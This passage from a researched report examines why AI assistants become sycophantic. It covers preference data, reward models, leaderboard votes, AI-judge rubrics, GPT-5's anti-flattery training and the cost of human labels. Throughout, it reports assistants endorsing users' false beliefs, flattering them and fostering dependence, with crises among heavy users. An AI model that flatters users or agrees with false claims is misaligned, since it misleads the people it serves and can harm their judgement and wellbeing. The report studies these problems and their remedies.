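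The team measured how common the problem is using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored the replies with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. The model that wrote the replies was told to endorse or correct, so the percentages may not hold for answers written without such instructions.

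#### Agreement that users deserve

An assistant should agree with a user who is right. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how the chosen answer compared with the rejected one in three sets of human comparisons.

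| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

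Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. That conclusion may need more caution, since 59% is well above the 55% that was enough to triple the rate of endorsement in the calculation above. The study did not train a model on any of the three datasets, and it did not separate agreement from other qualities that might have made the agreeable answers better. It gives firmer evidence that the preference depends on who judges, what they judge and the instructions they are given, all of which developers can change.

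Sycophancy also has sources other than preference data. The same team gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. OpenAI had similarly suspected that memory made flattery worse in some cases. Without a profile, the rates for these widely used assistants ranged from 0.2% to 48%.

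### When users judge their own conversations

Crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test judged answers to someone else's mistake. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or down is judging an answer to their own question, so a user with a false belief may reward an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that preference data will be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers. If they are right, using separate labellers would reduce sycophancy even if those labellers were no better informed than the users.

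That remedy has a practical drawback. Lambert, who credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the same question, points out that someone has to choose a reply before a conversation with several turns can continue. If the person chatting isn't allowed to choose, someone else has to be available to do it in real time.

Users may also approve of answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers warn that such validation can weaken people's judgement and make them less inclined to be considerate.

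Return visits, which had favoured HH, have the same weakness as a measure of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more, so the result does not prove that heavy use caused the harm. Either way, a product can gain daily visits from people who are doing badly. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Asking users months later whether the advice had helped would be slower and more expensive than counting clicks, but closer to what developers want to know.

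### Votes on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. They bring their own questions and cost nothing to recruit, so Arena covers a wider range of requests than most paid projects. It has the same weakness as the thumbs buttons, which is that the person who asked the question also judges the answers.

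Arena voters favoured agreeable answers more strongly when the stakes were higher. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, the more agreeable answer's share of votes exceeded the less agreeable one's by 8 points when little depended on the user's claim, and by 16 points when a lot did. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, the margin instead fell from 13 points to 3 as the stakes rose.

Presentation can also affect votes. Length and formatting explained part of the gap between Arena votes and forum votes in Wang and colleagues' reward-model experiments. Lambert writes that in human comparisons generally, people can give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

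A ranking can mislead even if every voter is careful, because developers choose which versions to enter. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and the random error in each version's rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that rating, its model will seem better than a rival of the same quality that was tested once. Retesting the top-rated version on new votes would remove this error.

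If the ten versions differ in how much they flatter people, selection is also likely to pick one of the more flattering ones, and that version will win a new test too. OpenAI chose HH this way from a handful of candidates. Developers can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic by choosing among finished models, even if they never use votes or clicks in training.

### Training against flattery

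OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, partly by scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This is similar to a remedy that Shapira and colleagues derive mathematically, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. In the example with a 55% preference, subtracting 0.20 from the endorsing answer's reward would keep the endorsement rate at its original 20%.

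On OpenAI's own offline sycophancy test (lower is better), GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o to free users, and 75% less often to paying users. The A/B results are more useful because the offline test resembled the training conversations. OpenAI does not say whether people or a model assigned the scores. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the results, some of the measured improvement may come from flattery that the grader does not recognise.

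The improvement required OpenAI to treat flattery as a fault even when users enjoy it, a decision it could not have derived from clicks. The company still had a commercial incentive to please users after it changed the reward used in training. Some users complained to OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began to let customers choose a friendlier personality.

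Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing raters' preferences with explicit rules or supervision by models. But an AI judge can also favour agreement if its instructions reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

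The team then trained copies of a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores. For each quality, one rubric promoted it and another promoted its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to avoid them. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 qualities, which the researchers had picked because they expected them to cause trouble. Twenty qualities chosen at random had no consistent effect. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can introduce the bias without any human rater, but not that most rubrics do.

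### How developers buy comparisons

Clicks and votes come from people using a model for their own purposes. Developers who want to control who judges and by what standard pay for labels, usually through companies that recruit and manage the raters. In Lambert's account from the buyer's side, the buyer and supplier first agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. The supplier then delivers labels in weekly batches, often over about six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 in his example.

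Buyers and raters use the first batches partly as practice, to refine the instructions, and the buyer can expect to discard more of this data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they are not, the team may have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. It often cannot pause, because suppliers schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that is never used to train a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of the business.

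Suppliers have an interest in making human data look scarce, good and widely used. They sometimes discount the first batches to win a customer, and Lambert reports that some have delivered what they promised only after a buyer threatened legal or financial action. Others have claimed customers they had never worked with. A supplier's client list or growth figures are therefore poor evidence that its labels improve models. Independent checks are rare because contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data. Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

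#### What a human label costs

Lambert's 2026 talk *Lecture 7* estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those prices, a $500,000 contract would buy 50,000 to 500,000 human comparisons, or more than 50 million from a model. Lambert expects the gap to widen because human labour costs stay roughly flat while models get cheaper for the same performance.

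The price of a human label depends on the task and on what the price includes. Skywork reported only $0.10 to $0.70 per label, but it managed fewer than 20 raters itself. Lambert's estimate is for a supplier that also has to recruit, train and supervise people and make a profit. A specialist who spends an hour comparing two legal briefs would cost far more than either figure.

Human labels are sometimes the better purchase, even at a hundred or more times the price of AI labels. For example, 100 unbiased human labels can match any number of labels from an AI judge with a 5-point bias. At Lambert's prices they would cost $100 to $1,000, which is little compared with the cost of releasing the wrong model. The saving from AI labels matters much more in training, where a developer may need hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

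### Paying professionals to write tasks

Lambert's account suggests that paid human work is moving away from routine examples. When ChatGPT appeared, developers relied on people to write example answers for training. Lambert says that AI-written answers have now largely replaced these, while developers still use both human and AI labels to compare answers. Apart from giving preferences, people now mainly write prompts and supply "challenging tasks at the frontier of model performance".

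GDPval and HealthBench use tasks and criteria written by professionals, but they are published tests, so they do not show how much of such material goes into training.

Rubric training gives developers a financial reason to make the change. Suppose a physician charges $200 to write and check a rubric for one medical question. Gunjal and colleagues' model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. Human judgements of all the pairs, at $1 to $10 each, would cost $120 to $1,200, and the developer might have to buy new ones when the model's answers changed. An AI judge can apply the same rubric to new answers as long as the medical advice holds. A rubric is therefore likely to be cheaper for prompts that a developer reuses, if the judge applies it correctly.

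This kind of work requires fewer judgements from each person, but each judgement takes more knowledge. Training can average out a crowdworker's careless choice, but an omission from a rubric can affect every answer the judge scores with it. It may therefore be better to pay a second physician to check the rubric than to pay for another rubric.

### Human labels written by chatbots

Buyers who pay for human judgement may receive a model's instead. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that some workers were handing their tasks to chatbots. At the prices Lambert gives, workers and subcontractors have an incentive to do this, because they can earn a dollar or more for a comparison that a model produces for less than a cent. They can also use models for rubrics and written explanations, where doing so saves much more time.

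Accuracy and agreement rates may not reveal this, just as they can miss raters who rely too much on AI advice. Developers can instead compare each worker's choices with those of popular chatbots. Suppose a worker and a chatbot are each right on 80% of comparisons and make their mistakes independently. They should agree 68% of the time, so a worker who agrees with the chatbot 95% of the time is probably copying. The test becomes weaker as both become more accurate. If each is right 95% of the time, an honest worker would agree with the chatbot about 91% of the time. Items that the chatbot gets wrong are again the most revealing, but a match on a few of them is not proof, since a misleading answer can lead people and models to the same mistake.

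Labels copied from an AI may do little harm in a training set, but they can hide an AI judge's bias from developers who bought human labels to measure it. Because developers can't tell from a label's price whether a person produced it, total spending on "human data" may overstate how much human judgement they receive.

### What laboratories' spending reveals

Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage that rivals would find hard to copy. Companies that could get comparisons for under a cent would be unlikely to keep paying dollars for human ones if they saw no benefit. Their spending is evidence that people still contribute something, at least in the companies' judgement. It is weaker evidence that the labels improve models, because Lambert thinks much of the data goes to waste.

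Spending also doesn't show which of the five human jobs the companies are paying for. The same invoice could cover comparisons for training, a sample to check an AI judge, or a specialist's knowledge of tax law. Lambert suggests that the advantage may lie partly in knowing what users ask and how they react, which a company with a popular assistant can learn without hiring anyone. Because companies have not published the mix of human and AI preference data in their latest models, outsiders cannot compare what they spend on each job with what it achieves.

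Lambert notes that studies after the early comparisons of AI and human labels used broader tests, including reasoning, and got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. He knows of no study that has worked out the best balance across all subjects, partly, he thinks, because academic researchers struggle to get good human data.
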